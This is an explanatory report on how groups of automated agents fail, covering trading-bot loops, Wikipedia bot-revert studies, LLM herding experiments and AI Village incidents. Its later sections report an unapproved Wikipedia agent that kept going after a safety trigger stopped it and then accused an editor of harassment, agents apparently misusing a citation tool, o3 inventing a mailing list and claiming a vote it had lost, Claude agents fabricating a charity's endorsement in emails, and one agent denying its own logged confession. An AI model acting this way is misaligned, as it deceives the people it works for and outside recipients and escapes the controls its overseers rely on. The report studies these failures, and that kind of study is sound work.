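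One way to tell such a case from an interaction failure is to ask what would have happened if the other participants had stopped reacting. If bordeebook had left its price alone, profnath would have set a price just below it and stayed there. Knight's server would have kept sending orders whatever anybody else did. The flash crash was a mixture of the two. The fund's program worked as designed, but it was a poor choice for an afternoon when traders were nervous, and it sold as fast as it did partly because of how other programs traded.

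Agents in a chat can fail because of one agent's mistake or because of how they interact. In *Agents of Chaos*, Ash alone was at fault for leaving two background programs running, but the hour-long relay between Ash and Flux took both agents. Knight could have found its fault by checking one server, whereas testing either Amazon pricing program alone would have shown a seller following a reasonable rule.

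### Traders built on language models

The programs on Amazon and at the fund followed fixed rules. A language-model trader can read the news and consider what other traders have done, so it could herd, or choose something because others have chosen it.

In the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) put language models through laboratory trading games that earlier researchers had designed for people. In these games, each trader gets a private clue about an asset's value and sees what earlier traders did. A trader who ignores the clue and copies the others is herding. The models mostly relied on their own clues, and did so more consistently than people. When the researchers told them to maximise profit, however, the models could be induced to herd when herding was profitable. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI advice might lead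 to fewer price bubbles, although even profitable herding could threaten financial stability.

Traders can also move together without copying anyone, just as reviewers built on one model can all miss the same fault. A low rate of herding therefore does not prevent this. In the laboratory each model had its own clue, but in a real market thousands of agents may read the same headline and decide to sell at the same moment.

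Feedback between trading bots seems to depend heavily on their instructions. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated stock market and gave language models written strategies, such as buying undervalued shares or following a trend. The models kept to these strategies, and the market produced both bubbles and sensible prices. Lopez-Lira warns that similar prompts could lead to correlated trading. Agents may not differ on their own, so owners who want variety may have to give them different instructions.

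The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the same worry in April 2025. It warned that AI-based strategies could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify a shock. The warning was about the future and the two papers describe simulated trading, so none of the three measures how language-model traders affect prices in a real market.

### From prices to messages

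The fast traders exchanged 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, far faster than any group chat moves. The Amazon sellers changed their prices only about once a day, but their loop still reached millions of dollars because nobody checked the prices between rounds. Two agents in a group chat could also keep a loop going over a weekend if nobody reads the channel, even if they write slowly.

Amplification can also happen in conversations with several agents, particularly when an agent treats activity as information. The fund's program sold more when volume was high, as if high volume meant there were plenty of buyers, but much of that volume came from the same contracts being traded back and forth. An agent that treats a busy thread as a sign of an important topic could make a similar mistake if most of the messages came from other agents.

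Halts are easier to use in a conversation than in a market. When buyers leave a market, people who have to sell get very low prices, but when agents stop posting in a channel, people can usually carry on talking. OpenClaw's guard against runaway exchanges is already a simple circuit breaker. The E-mini halt suggests refining it so that agents can keep reading and revising their drafts during the pause but can't post. If the agents are also moving files or money, a halt needs more care because it may interrupt them halfway through a task.

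Deciding what should trigger a halt is harder. A price is a single number, so an exchange can define trouble as a 10% move in five minutes. Software can also count messages, but the count can't be used to tell whether they are true. Marta's team ended up with a release date that nobody had chosen after only four calm messages.

Markets also reward people for correcting errors. Anyone who bought Accenture shares for far less than they were worth stood to make a profit, at least until the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, and such buyers help pull prices back up. There is no automatic reward for pointing out that Scribe's note is wrong. An exchange can also cancel a trade after the close, but an administrator who deletes the note cannot undo what Joel has already told a customer.

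## Did Wikipedia's bots really fight each other?

Wikipedia keeps every version of every page, with the time of each edit and the account that made it, so researchers can follow its bots about as closely as they can follow trading programs. The bots are scripts, written and run by individual editors, that do repetitive work such as correcting spelling, removing vandalism and repairing links. Most of the bots in this section are older than today's language models. In 2017 two research teams examined how the bots had treated each other's edits and disagreed about whether the bots were fighting.

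### A hundred reverts per bot

*Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) covers 13 language editions of Wikipedia over its first ten years, from 2001 to 2010. The researchers measured disagreement by counting reverts, which are edits that undo another editor's change by restoring an earlier version of the page. To find reverts, they computed a short code, or hash, from the full text of each version. Versions with the same hash have the same text. If version 12 of a page matches version 10, whoever saved version 12 reverted the editor who saved version 11. Software can make this comparison in any language without analysing what the text means.

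On the English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the ten years, while the average human editor reverted other people 3 times. The bot average was 24 on the German Wikipedia and 185 on the Portuguese one.

The bots' exchanges were slow, typically with about a month between one revert and the next in the same pair of bots. People most often reverted each other after two minutes, a day or a year. Tsvetkova and colleagues explain that a bot works through a long series of articles and must wait several seconds between edits, whereas people can get live reports of changes to the few articles they follow. Bots also tended to return each other's reverts, while in pairs of people one editor usually did all the reverting.

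Most of the disagreement was between bots that maintained links between language editions, such as the link from the English article on Japan to the French one. The articles with the most reverts between bots, including those on Uzbekistan, Niels Bohr and Arnold Schwarzenegger, tended to be the same in every language. People, by contrast, mostly fought over local subjects. The researchers thought the likely causes were that bot owners had no formal way to coordinate with each other and that naming rules differed slightly between languages.

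The paper's claims are more cautious than its title. The researchers say the figure of 105 does not mean that bots fight more than people, because bots make far more edits and a smaller share of those edits are reverts. The difference between German and Portuguese bots disappeared once the researchers accounted for how much each group edited. They also believed that the conflict was already over, because in 2013 many editions began to take their language links from Wikidata, a shared database. They still concluded that bots designed to collaborate "may end up in continuous disagreement", sometimes for years.

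### A second reading of the records

Later in 2017, *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker) challenged that conclusion. Geiger and Halfaker had each taken part in Wikipedia for more than ten years and had helped to develop bots. Halfaker also worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia. They therefore had a stake in the question, but they published their data and code for others to check.

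In March 2013, a bot called Addbot reverted 146,614 contributions by other bots in 20 days. It was cleaning up the old language links in each article, which the move to Wikidata had made redundant. Its owner had described the job in advance and got permission. Judged by reverts alone, this would be the most aggressive act by a bot in Wikipedia's history.

Geiger and Halfaker then collected every revert of one bot by another in seven language editions from 2001 to 2016. They found 561,936 in articles. Half of these came more than 62 days after the edit they undid, and in 94% of cases the reverted bot never responded on that page.

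This and the earlier finding that bots tend to return each other's reverts can both be true, because Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots across a whole language edition, while Geiger and Halfaker looked at one page at a time. Two link-repairing bots can undo each other's work on hundreds of different pages without ever going back and forth on any of them.

Geiger and Halfaker used edit summaries, the short notes that editors attach to their changes, to find out why bots reverted each other. Bots on the English Wikipedia must leave informative ones. The researchers looked for recurring phrases in the summaries, inspected examples of what the bots had changed, and wrote more than 60 search patterns to sort the reverts by type. They checked a random sample of the matches for each type. In English articles, 45% of the reverts fixed double redirects, which occur when one forwarding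 page leads to another, and 49% maintained links between languages.

They give two estimates of how much real conflict was left. For the more cautious one, they counted every revert they had identified as part of a fight, every one they could not classify, and every one whose summary contained the word "revert". These made up 3.5% of reverts between bots in articles across the seven languages, which they round up to "no more than 4%". For the narrower estimate, they kept only reverts made within 180 days of the original edit by bots that had clashed with each other more than once on the same page. That left 3,007 reverts, or about 0.5%.

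The narrower figure looks too low even by their own labels. They labeled 1.39% of the reverts in English articles as parts of fights. That is about 3,400 reverts, more than the 3,007 for all seven languages. A fight spread over many pages, with one revert on each, would not meet the narrower test.

Their percentages also cannot simply replace the earlier study's findings, because the studies cover different periods. Reverts between bots peaked in all seven languages in 2013, when bots were removing the old language links, and this harmless work lowers the share of reverts that were fights. That share may have been higher from 2001 to 2010, but it would have to be more than ten times the cautious estimate to reach even half.

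### How cooperation can look like a fight

In interviews, Tsvetkova and colleagues had mentioned Xqbot and DarknessBot as an example of bots in conflict. Geiger and Halfaker traced what the two bots had done to the page "Japan-United States relations".

Every Wikipedia article has one official title. Other likely titles are redirects, pages that contain only an instruction to forward the reader. When somebody renames an article, its existing redirects still point to the old title, which has itself become a redirect. Several bots repair such double redirects by pointing the first page straight to the article. In this case, events unfolded as follows:

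1. In July 2008, an editor renamed the article, replacing the hyphen in its title with a longer dash. The hyphenated title became a redirect to the new one.
2. In February 2009, a second editor added a space on each side of the dash. The hyphenated title now led to the unspaced title, which led to the spaced one.
3. Less than five hours later, Xqbot pointed the hyphenated title directly to the spaced one.
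4. In September 2009, a third editor took the spaces out again, which created another double redirect.
5. DarknessBot pointed the hyphenated title directly to the unspaced one.

After the last step, the redirect page contained exactly the same text as before Xqbot's edit. The hashes matched, so under the standard method this counted as DarknessBot reverting Xqbot. The same thing happened 24 more times within a few minutes, because many other redirects led to the same article.

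Both bots did what their owners wanted and used the same code for the repair. If Xqbot had found the second double redirect first, it would have made the same edit, and nobody would have counted a fight between two bots. Any disagreement was between the people who renamed the article. The second and third editors both cited Wikipedia's style guide, which had apparently changed between their edits.

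Some bots undo each other's edits over and over as a normal part of their work. When an administrator locks a page against editing, one bot adds a notice, and when the lock expires, another bot removes the notice. The page where English-language editors report vandals had 54,946 reverts between bots. Some bots add reports to this page, and others remove them once an administrator has dealt with them.

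### Two real fights

Mathbot maintained alphabetical lists of mathematicians and mathematical topics. It wrote each link in a long form that gave the article's title twice, once as the destination and once as the text to display. Every month or two, FrescoBot, which shortened such links, removed the repetition, and Mathbot restored it at its next daily update. Readers would have seen the same list either way. The two bots made 41 reverts between April 2010 and October 2012, when someone raised the matter on a discussion page and the developer fixed it.

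AnomieBOT and CyberBot II reverted each other much faster. CyberBot II was supposed to find references with dead links and add a link to a saved copy in the Internet Archive. In July 2016, a bug made it delete part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT, which repairs broken references, restored the missing part, and CyberBot II deleted it again. They reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages, including 41 times in four days on the article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic. After several editors complained, CyberBot II's developer switched it off, fixed the bug and restarted it.

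Even the faster pair averaged only about one revert every two hours on that page, while Mathbot and FrescoBot averaged one every three weeks. Neither fight would have triggered OpenClaw's guard against runaway exchanges, which looks for twenty messages within a minute. To catch slow fights, a limit would have to count repeated reversals of the same text over weeks or months.

A third fight started because two bots were following different instructions. In August 2009, editors decided to rename a category of video games, and an administrator told a bot called Cydebot to move the articles to the new name. But the administrator forgot to update the page that another bot, RussBot, consulted. RussBot moved the articles back, and Cydebot moved them again. RussBot's developer was watching closely and soon corrected the page. Agents built on language models could easily have the same problem if a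 decision reaches one agent's context window and not another's.

### Telling a fight from a repair

A revert shows that a page went back to an earlier state, but not that two bots had incompatible goals. None of the other obvious clues settles the question alone. Fast reverts are more suspicious than slow ones, but Mathbot and FrescoBot fought slowly. Repeated reverts on one page are a better sign, but bots also repeatedly add and remove lock notices without being in conflict. Edit summaries can be wrong too. CyberBot II's summaries still described it as "rescuing" references while it was deleting them.

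A more direct test is whether the exchange would have continued if people had left the page alone. If the editors had stopped renaming the article on Japan and the United States, Xqbot and DarknessBot would have had nothing more to repair. Mathbot and FrescoBot needed no further human edits to keep going. The same test would have exposed the false alarm in *Agents of Chaos*, where a person's prompts kept two agents talking. Researchers usually can't run this test on old records, so they have to reconstruct what set off each edit, as Geiger and Halfaker did.

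The same mistake is easy to make in a team's workspace. Suppose Marta moves the release from Thursday to Monday and then back to Thursday. Planner enters the first change in a shared calendar and Scribe enters the second. The calendar's history now shows one agent reversing another's edit, although both followed her instructions. An owner who counted such reversals as conflict would find more of it in a team that often changed its plans, even if the agents never disagreed.

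Geiger and Halfaker also point out that editors have intense disputes about what bots should do, and that many of these never appear as reverts, so a lack of reverts doesn't prove harmony. When a dispute does produce reverts, they may show little of it. Mathbot's lists also linked to redirects and to pages that list several meanings of a term. Other bots kept replacing these links, and Mathbot kept restoring them. Once an editor noticed, people argued for two months and 17,500 words about whether the lists should contain such links.

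### The Bot Approvals Group

Tsvetkova and colleagues blamed bot conflicts on the lack of a formal way for owners to coordinate. The English Wikipedia did have a formal process, but it focused on approving bots one at a time. The Bot Approvals Group, a standing committee of bot developers and other editors, has existed in some form since 2004. Owners must apply to the group with a well-defined task before their bots may edit articles, and any editor can raise concerns. Wikipedia's bot policy also requires bots to be harmless and useful and to have separate accounts from their owners.

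Addbot's owner, Adam Shoreland, went through this process before removing the language links. Removing them was the 32nd task Shoreland had proposed for the bot. Members of the group discussed the request and approved it within two days. Shoreland also got permission from other language editions and set up a public page showing where and when Addbot would run.

Owners remain responsible for their bots after approval and must respond when editors report a problem. If they don't, the group can withdraw its approval. Any administrator can also temporarily block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its approved task. Geiger and Halfaker therefore argue that researchers should study a bot and its developer as a single unit. Many developers name their bots after themselves, as Xqt did with Xqbot.

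The cases are stronger evidence for having a responsible owner than for requiring approval in advance. AnomieBOT and CyberBot II both had approval for their tasks, but that didn't stop the bug. The fight ended because editors knew whom to contact and that person could switch the bot off. In every real conflict that Geiger and Halfaker examined, editors had already found and resolved the problem. That is a good record, though the researchers would have found it harder to recognise a conflict that nobody had discussed. An owner also can't fix a problem that nobody reports, as the two years of Mathbot's edits show.

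### Language-model agents on Wikipedia

Both studies could identify most bots because their owners had registered or labelled them. Language models have made this harder, since people can use them to write whole articles without saying so.

English Wikipedia tightened its rules on AI-generated content in two steps. In August 2025, it changed its guideline on speedy deletion in response to a flood of AI-generated articles, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. On 20 March 2026, editors accepted a broader ban, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Adair (2026) explains in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that the previous guideline had only prohibited generating new articles from scratch. More than 40 editors discussed the change, and they overwhelmingly supported it.

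Wikipedia's guideline on large language models now prohibits editors from using them to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided that they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate articles from other language editions if they know the language well enough to check the result. In June 2026, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales told the news agency AFP that AI was still not trustworthy enough to edit articles directly (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

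The best-documented case of a language-model agent editing Wikipedia is TomWikiAssist, an account that started editing in the first week of March, shortly before that month's ban. It created several articles, including one on Long Bets. Human reviewers recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the account then said it was an AI agent, built with Anthropic's Claude and running on OpenClaw. It had not been approved as a bot. An editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude, the agent stopped responding, and another editor blocked the account.

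Several days later, the editor who had blocked the agent asked on its discussion page what it was for. The agent answered at length and named its supposed operator. Someone posted the string of characters again, but this time it had no effect. The agent wrote a complaint accusing the editor of harassment and asked uninvolved editors to file it formally. Administrators then took away its access to the discussion page too. One editor searched the agent's public code and found evidence that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts to stop the agent.

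The agent also published blog posts about the dispute. Its operator, Bryan Jacobs, told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience, according to Gizmodo. The posts are therefore weak evidence of what the agent would have done without a person's encouragement, though many readers took them as a sign of independence.

Like Xqbot, TomWikiAssist had an operator, but editors had no agreed way to reach this person. They could not be sure that the name the agent gave was correct, and Wikipedia has strict rules against revealing users' identities. Some editors argued that the rule against "bot-like editing" already covered AI agents. Others replied that the rule was meant for accounts that edit very quickly or in large volumes, whereas an agent can work at a human pace. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings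 and connected through residential internet addresses. It stopped editing, and an administrator blocked it.

In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation announced that it had found edits by agents it believed OpenAI operated. According to Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, nobody had disclosed these agents or asked for approval. According to the foundation's statement in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), almost all the edits were tests, and none were on pages general readers would see. But some appeared to be attempts to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other websites. Other agents left notes about their tasks in a public note-taking tool that the foundation hosts.

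The foundation found no evidence that the agents had used its sites to coordinate. However, Fortune (2026) reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over an unrelated German wiki earlier that year and used it as a message board. Neither the foundation's findings nor the accounts of TomWikiAssist and HermeneuticMind describe two language-model agents reverting each other on Wikipedia. If two undisclosed agents reverted each other, the page history would look like a dispute between two people.

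## How does one agent's mistake become the group's belief?

In practice, a group of agents believes a claim when its members repeat it and act on it. A mistake they agree on is harder to catch than a disagreement, which may lead them to undo each other's work often enough for somebody to notice. Anyone scrolling through Marta's channel would have seen Scribe and Planner apparently agreeing on a release date that nobody had chosen.

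A group can arrive at a false belief either because the agents all make the same mistake separately or because one makes it and the others copy it.

### Five agents with the same blind spot

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

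Suppose five agents are each right 80% of the time and make errors independently. A majority vote gives the correct answer 94% of the time. If the agents always make the same errors, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single agent.

If the agents all give the same answer on half of the questions and err independently on the other half, the majority is right 87% of the time. Adding agents would improve accuracy only on the second half, so even a thousand of them could not get above 90% overall.

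Correlated errors also make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. When five independent agents all give the same answer, it is right 99.9% of the time. Agents that share their errors agree on every question but are still wrong on one in five. A person who sees five matching answers can't tell whether the agents are independent without knowing how they reached those answers.

Kozobarich cites an example from *Agents of Chaos* in which two agents correctly rejected a suspicious request. Both had relied on the same sign of the sender's identity, which an attacker might have controlled, but they then treated their agreement as a second check.

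### When copying makes sense

Agents that could have corrected each other may copy each other instead. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described information cascades, in which later participants copy earlier ones and disregard their own evidence. This can happen even if everyone behaves sensibly.

Suppose several agents must decide in turn which of two faults caused a crash. Each has a private clue that points to the right fault 70% of the time. Each can see what the earlier agents chose, but not their clues.

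The first agent follows its clue. If the second agent's clue agrees, it makes the same choice. If not, the two clues cancel out, and in the model an undecided agent follows its own clue. Suppose the first two agents chose the same fault and the third agent's clue points to the other one. The third agent has two clues against one, so it does better to copy. The fourth agent learns nothing from the third's choice, because the third would have made the same choice whatever its clue was. So even if the fourth agent's clue also points to the other fault, it still has two clues against one and copies, as does everyone after it.

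The first two clues are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the remaining 42% of cases they conflict, and the third agent is in the same position as the first. The chance that the group eventually locks into the wrong answer is therefore

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 0.155

or about 15%. If 101 agents with the same clues voted without seeing each other's choices, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. The cascade wastes almost all of the group's evidence, because on average it starts after only three or four choices.

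A cascade is also fragile, because it rests on a surplus of only two clues however many agents have joined. Two opposing clues are enough to restore doubt if everybody can see them. If agents posted their clues along with their choices, later agents could weigh all the evidence, and a large group would almost always end up right.

### Thirteen models and 48 songs

Language models do not necessarily weigh evidence like the agents in this model. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests how they react to other agents' choices by adapting the Music Lab study, an experiment on people. In that 2006 study, the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let people download songs by unknown bands from nine parallel online markets, or "worlds", which all had the same 48 songs. In eight worlds, people saw how often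 earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song, and in the ninth they saw no counts. If a song became a hit in one world and failed in another, the difference had to come from chance and imitation.

Hashemi and colleagues ran such an experiment with each of 13 models. They generated 48 new songs, which could not have been in any model's training data, and supplied only the titles and lyrics. Each agent received a short persona with an age, gender, country and favourite kinds of music. It picked four titles, read those lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. Each agent did this only once. The agents sent no messages and kept no memory, so they were much simpler than the agents in a Slack channel.

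Each model had one independent world of 1,440 agents, who saw no recommendation counts. It also had eight weak-influence worlds and eight strong-influence worlds, with 720 agents in each. In the weak-influence worlds, agents saw how many recommendations each song had so far, with the titles in random order. In the strong-influence worlds, agents also saw the counts, but the most recommended songs came first. There were 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all.

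The researchers measured how far each world's recommendations moved away from the independent ones. If p(i) is song i's share of all recommendations in an influence world and q(i) is its share in the independent world, the divergence is

D = Σ p(i) log( p(i) / q(i) )

D is zero when all the shares match. Under strong influence it averaged 1.19 across the 13 models. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, a typical recommendation went to a song with about 3.3 times the share it had earned on its own. The models' average divergence was about four times the human figure under strong influence and about nine times under weak influence.

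The hits also changed from world to world. Under strong influence, a song's share differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between two worlds of the same model. That is more than the average song's entire share, which is 2.1% with 48 songs. Between two random halves of the independent world, the difference was only 0.3 points.

Much of this depended on the first few agents. The table shows two correlations under strong influence, where 1 means a perfect match. The first compares songs' popularity with the choices made without counts. The second compares the first 30 participants' choices with the later choices of everyone else.

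| Population | Match with independent choices | Match with the first 30 |
|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.12 | 1.00 |

With Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, the first 30 agents determined almost the entire song ranking for the 690 who followed, and the songs' appeal hardly mattered.

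People's early mistakes tended to fade. In 15 of the 16 human worlds with counts, later downloads matched the independent ranking better than earlier ones. Among the models, the average change in this match under strong influence was close to zero. Hashemi and colleagues note that a longer run might still have corrected the mistakes.

### How much reasoning protects

Five of the 13 were reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Under strong influence, the other eight moved 3.2 times as far from their independent choices as the reasoning models did. GPT-5 nearly matched people. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all reasoning models, were also slightly more predictable from world to world than people were.

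Reasoning models were only partly protected. GPT-5 nano is one, but it diverged more than some models that do not reason. General ability may matter as much, since models with higher scores on a broad index of performance diverged less. Hashemi and colleagues expect newer models to herd less on simple tasks like this one. They also warn that argument and pressure between agents, which their experiment did not allow, might make herding worse. The models that herded less did not reliably correct themselves.

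The multiples are only a rough comparison with people, because the experiments differed. People listened to songs, chose how many to sample and downloaded the ones they liked, whereas the models read lyrics, sampled exactly four songs and recommended them. With weak influence, people also saw the songs in a grid instead of a list. Hashemi and colleagues therefore call the human results a qualitative benchmark and say that only a matched experiment with people could rule out these differences as the explanation for the gap between people and models. Even when the order was random, people favoured songs near the top of the list much more than most models did, so part of their apparent response to popularity under strong influence was probably a response to position.

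Letting each agent read 12 songs instead of four also reduced the average divergence under strong influence, from 1.19 to 0.75. An agent choosing from 48 songs by title alone has little to go on except the counts, and it can't recommend a song it hasn't read. This may explain why most models here seem to have herded more than people, while the models in Hansen and Lee's trading games, where each had its own clue, herded less.

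Taste in songs has no right answer, so the experiment shows how a group can get stuck on an arbitrary choice, which is not quite the same as a false belief. The closest workplace equivalent would be agents that see how many others have endorsed each proposal and open only the few with the most endorsements.

### Do agents agree in order to please?

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to, is a common explanation for errors that spread among agents. Developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to rule out this explanation.

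The researchers gave 7,300 tasks in fields such as medicine, finance, coding and ethics to groups of mostly three, five or seven agents. In most of the tasks that did not involve coding, each agent first answered alone, then read the others' answers, reasons and stated confidence and could revise its own answer. This went on for up to five rounds. The groups got 3,543 tasks wrong, and 3,211 of these failures took more than one round. The researchers then used language models to label what went wrong in each failure. A transcript, or trace, could receive several labels, and the labels agreed fairly well with human annotators' labels on a sample of 200.

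Of 3,211 traces, one contained sycophancy and 156 (about 5%) contained weakly challenged reasoning, where agents let a poor argument pass or made little use of good evidence.

However, 1,053 traces, almost a third, had a label for agents that agreed because others did or treated consensus as evidence. The study's definition of sycophancy also covers agreeing with a majority without evaluating its claim, so the two categories overlap. Each problem in a trace received only one specific label, and nearly all the overlapping cases went into the larger category. The single case of sycophancy therefore reflects how problems were labeled more than how often agents deferred to each other.

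The figure of 156 is probably also too low. When Pitre and colleagues labelled 500 successful debates with a prompt that did not reveal the outcome, they found communication problems in 34.6%, compared with 18.4% of comparable failed debates. They explain that the new prompt detected minor issues, such as weakly challenged reasoning, that the original prompt missed.

The traces show agents adopting answers because other agents held them, but not why the agents were swayed. One possible cause is training to please people. An agent may also copy the others because they might have better evidence, as in a cascade. Or it may find a bad argument convincing because it has the same blind spot as the agent that made it. A less agreeable model would help most with the first cause. To separate the causes, researchers could keep the arguments the same and vary only how many agents endorse each answer.

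In the study, successful and failed debates differed more in what happened after a mistake than in whether one occurred. About 91% of the successful debates also contained at least one error, and reasoning errors were equally common in successes and failures, at 35%. But the agents converged too early in 71% of the failures and only 20% of the successes. They stuck to a wrong reading of the problem after a correction in 60% of failures and 8% of successes. Part of that last gap is true by definition, because a group that never drops a wrong reading will rarely give the right answer.

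New errors were most frequent in the second round, when agents first saw each other's answers. The agents' stated confidence was little help in detecting errors. On a 100-point scale, it rose by an average of 10.5 points in debates that ended with a wrong answer and 5.5 points in debates that ended with the right one.

### The contact list that never existed

AI Digest, a group that tracks what AI can do, began the AI Village in April 2025 with four agents that ran for two hours a day. By the time of Kozobarich's 2026 account, 27 agents were running for eight hours a day. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a memory file that it writes itself. After every 40 actions, the agent decides what to add to the file, and when the file gets too long, it writes a shorter version. Kozobarich observes that this process tends to keep conclusions but drop the doubts attached to them.

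In the spring of 2025, the agents were organising an event in San Francisco where people would celebrate a story the agents had written. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, OpenAI's o3 referred to a mailing list of 93 people that did not exist and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Claude Sonnet 3.7 created an empty file whose name described it as an export of the list. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, although several people told them repeatedly that there had never been any. Claude Opus 4 eventually "rebuilt" the list from its own mailbox, but the new list contained only the agents themselves and the project's helpdesk.

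The agents' search created things that seemed to support the claim, first the empty file and later the rebuilt list. This may be the hunt for a missing document that Kozobarich describes, although she says it lasted one day.

In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, a later report from the project, Tekofsky says the mistake wasted more than eight hours and blames "sycophantic agreement". AI Digest's earlier recap offers the simpler explanation that the other agents tended to take o3's statements at face value and write them into their memories, where the claims later looked like established facts.

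o3's own mistake may have had a similar origin. Tekofsky reports that o3 often made up plausible placeholder data when it could not find the real thing, and later lost track of the fact that it was fake. The project eventually removed o3 from the Village after months in which it had repeatedly spread false information.

### A rejection becomes an endorsement

A few months later, a false claim left the chat and reached people outside. The agents' goal was to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built an online tool to help people check whether they qualified for benefits, and the four Claude agents set out to promote it to charities. Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, follows the claim from message to message:

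1. Only one charity, Heifer International, replied. It sent separate rejections to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that such a polite refusal showed that Heifer had reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and it called this "social proof".
3. The others repeated the claim. Claude Opus 4.1 did so even though its memory file also recorded the rejection it had received itself.
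4. The claim grew over dozens of emails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told another charity that Heifer had tested how fast the tool loaded, a test that o3 had done. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had adopted the tool, and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was deploying it globally.

In two weeks, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails for this project and another one, most of which contained false statements. They had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. The project's staff have since told the agents not to send unsolicited email.

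The other project suggests a second cause besides a rumour spreading from one agent to the rest. There the agents were promoting a word game to journalists. Most of the Claude agents drifted from the facts within five to ten emails, although no single false claim had started it, and between them they invented users and testimonials. Tekofsky also found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had independently come up with much the same exaggerations about Heifer. The Claude models apparently shared a tendency to embellish, which is a correlated error, and the chat gave them the same material to embellish.

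Agents exposed to the claim did not always repeat it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took part in the same chat and sent seven accurate emails, while OpenAI's GPT-5 sent seven that contained the false endorsement. With one copy of each model and so few emails, the difference could be chance. Tekofsky says the Village proves that such things can happen but doesn't measure how often they do. She also reports that the agents of late 2025 tended to be more truthful than those of the spring.

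A group can also lose a true belief. In one Village game, agents secretly drew the role of saboteur. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said in the public chat that it had drawn the role, then denied having said so. According to Kozobarich, Claude Opus 4.6 produced the logs with the time of the message, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the chat. Some agents could not find the message and began to doubt the evidence. The agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information.

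### When discussion corrects a mistake

Agents in the Village have also caught each other's errors. During preparations for the San Francisco event, users suggested a public vote on whether o3 should stay in charge. o3 announced a result in its own favour without checking. Claude Sonnet 3.7 counted the votes and found that nine of the 13 were against o3, which then gave up the position. This error was easier to correct than the one about the mailing list, because any agent could recount the votes but no search could prove that the list had never existed.

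*The Best Lack All Conviction* describes another quick correction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would answer a reader's question on its blog, and said it had mentioned the question earlier. But Claude Opus 4.5 had mentioned it, 12 minutes before, and the reader's comment was on Opus 4.5's blog. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked for the comment, could not find it, and reported the discrepancy 13 minutes after its announcement.

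The debates that Pitre and colleagues studied offer broader evidence. In 20.7% of them, most agents started with a wrong answer and the group ended with the right one. In only 3.6% did a group lose a correct majority. Groups started with a correct majority in about 39% of debates and finished with the right answer in about 56%. The balance depended on the subject:

| Questions | Wrong majority corrected | Correct majority lost |
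|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 56.2% | 0.4% |
| Combining facts (HotpotQA) | 24.9% | 4.8% |
| Combining facts (MuSiQue) | 16.3% | 1.8% |
| General knowledge | 13.2% | 1.4% |
| Finance | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Ethics | 3.3% | 12.3% |

The medical result looks too good. Over 92% of those debates started with a wrong majority, perhaps because many agents first failed to state an answer. A simple average of the other five rows gives about 14% corrected and 4% lost, so discussion still helped overall. Discussion did harm in ethics, where agents had no document or calculation that could settle a disagreement.

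Access to outside source material reduced failures the most. On the two sets of questions that require combining facts, groups failed 74.6% of the time without it and 36.4% with it. Increasing the group from three agents to seven brought no significant improvement. A correct minority lost the argument in 17.7% of debates with seven agents, compared with 11.4% with three.

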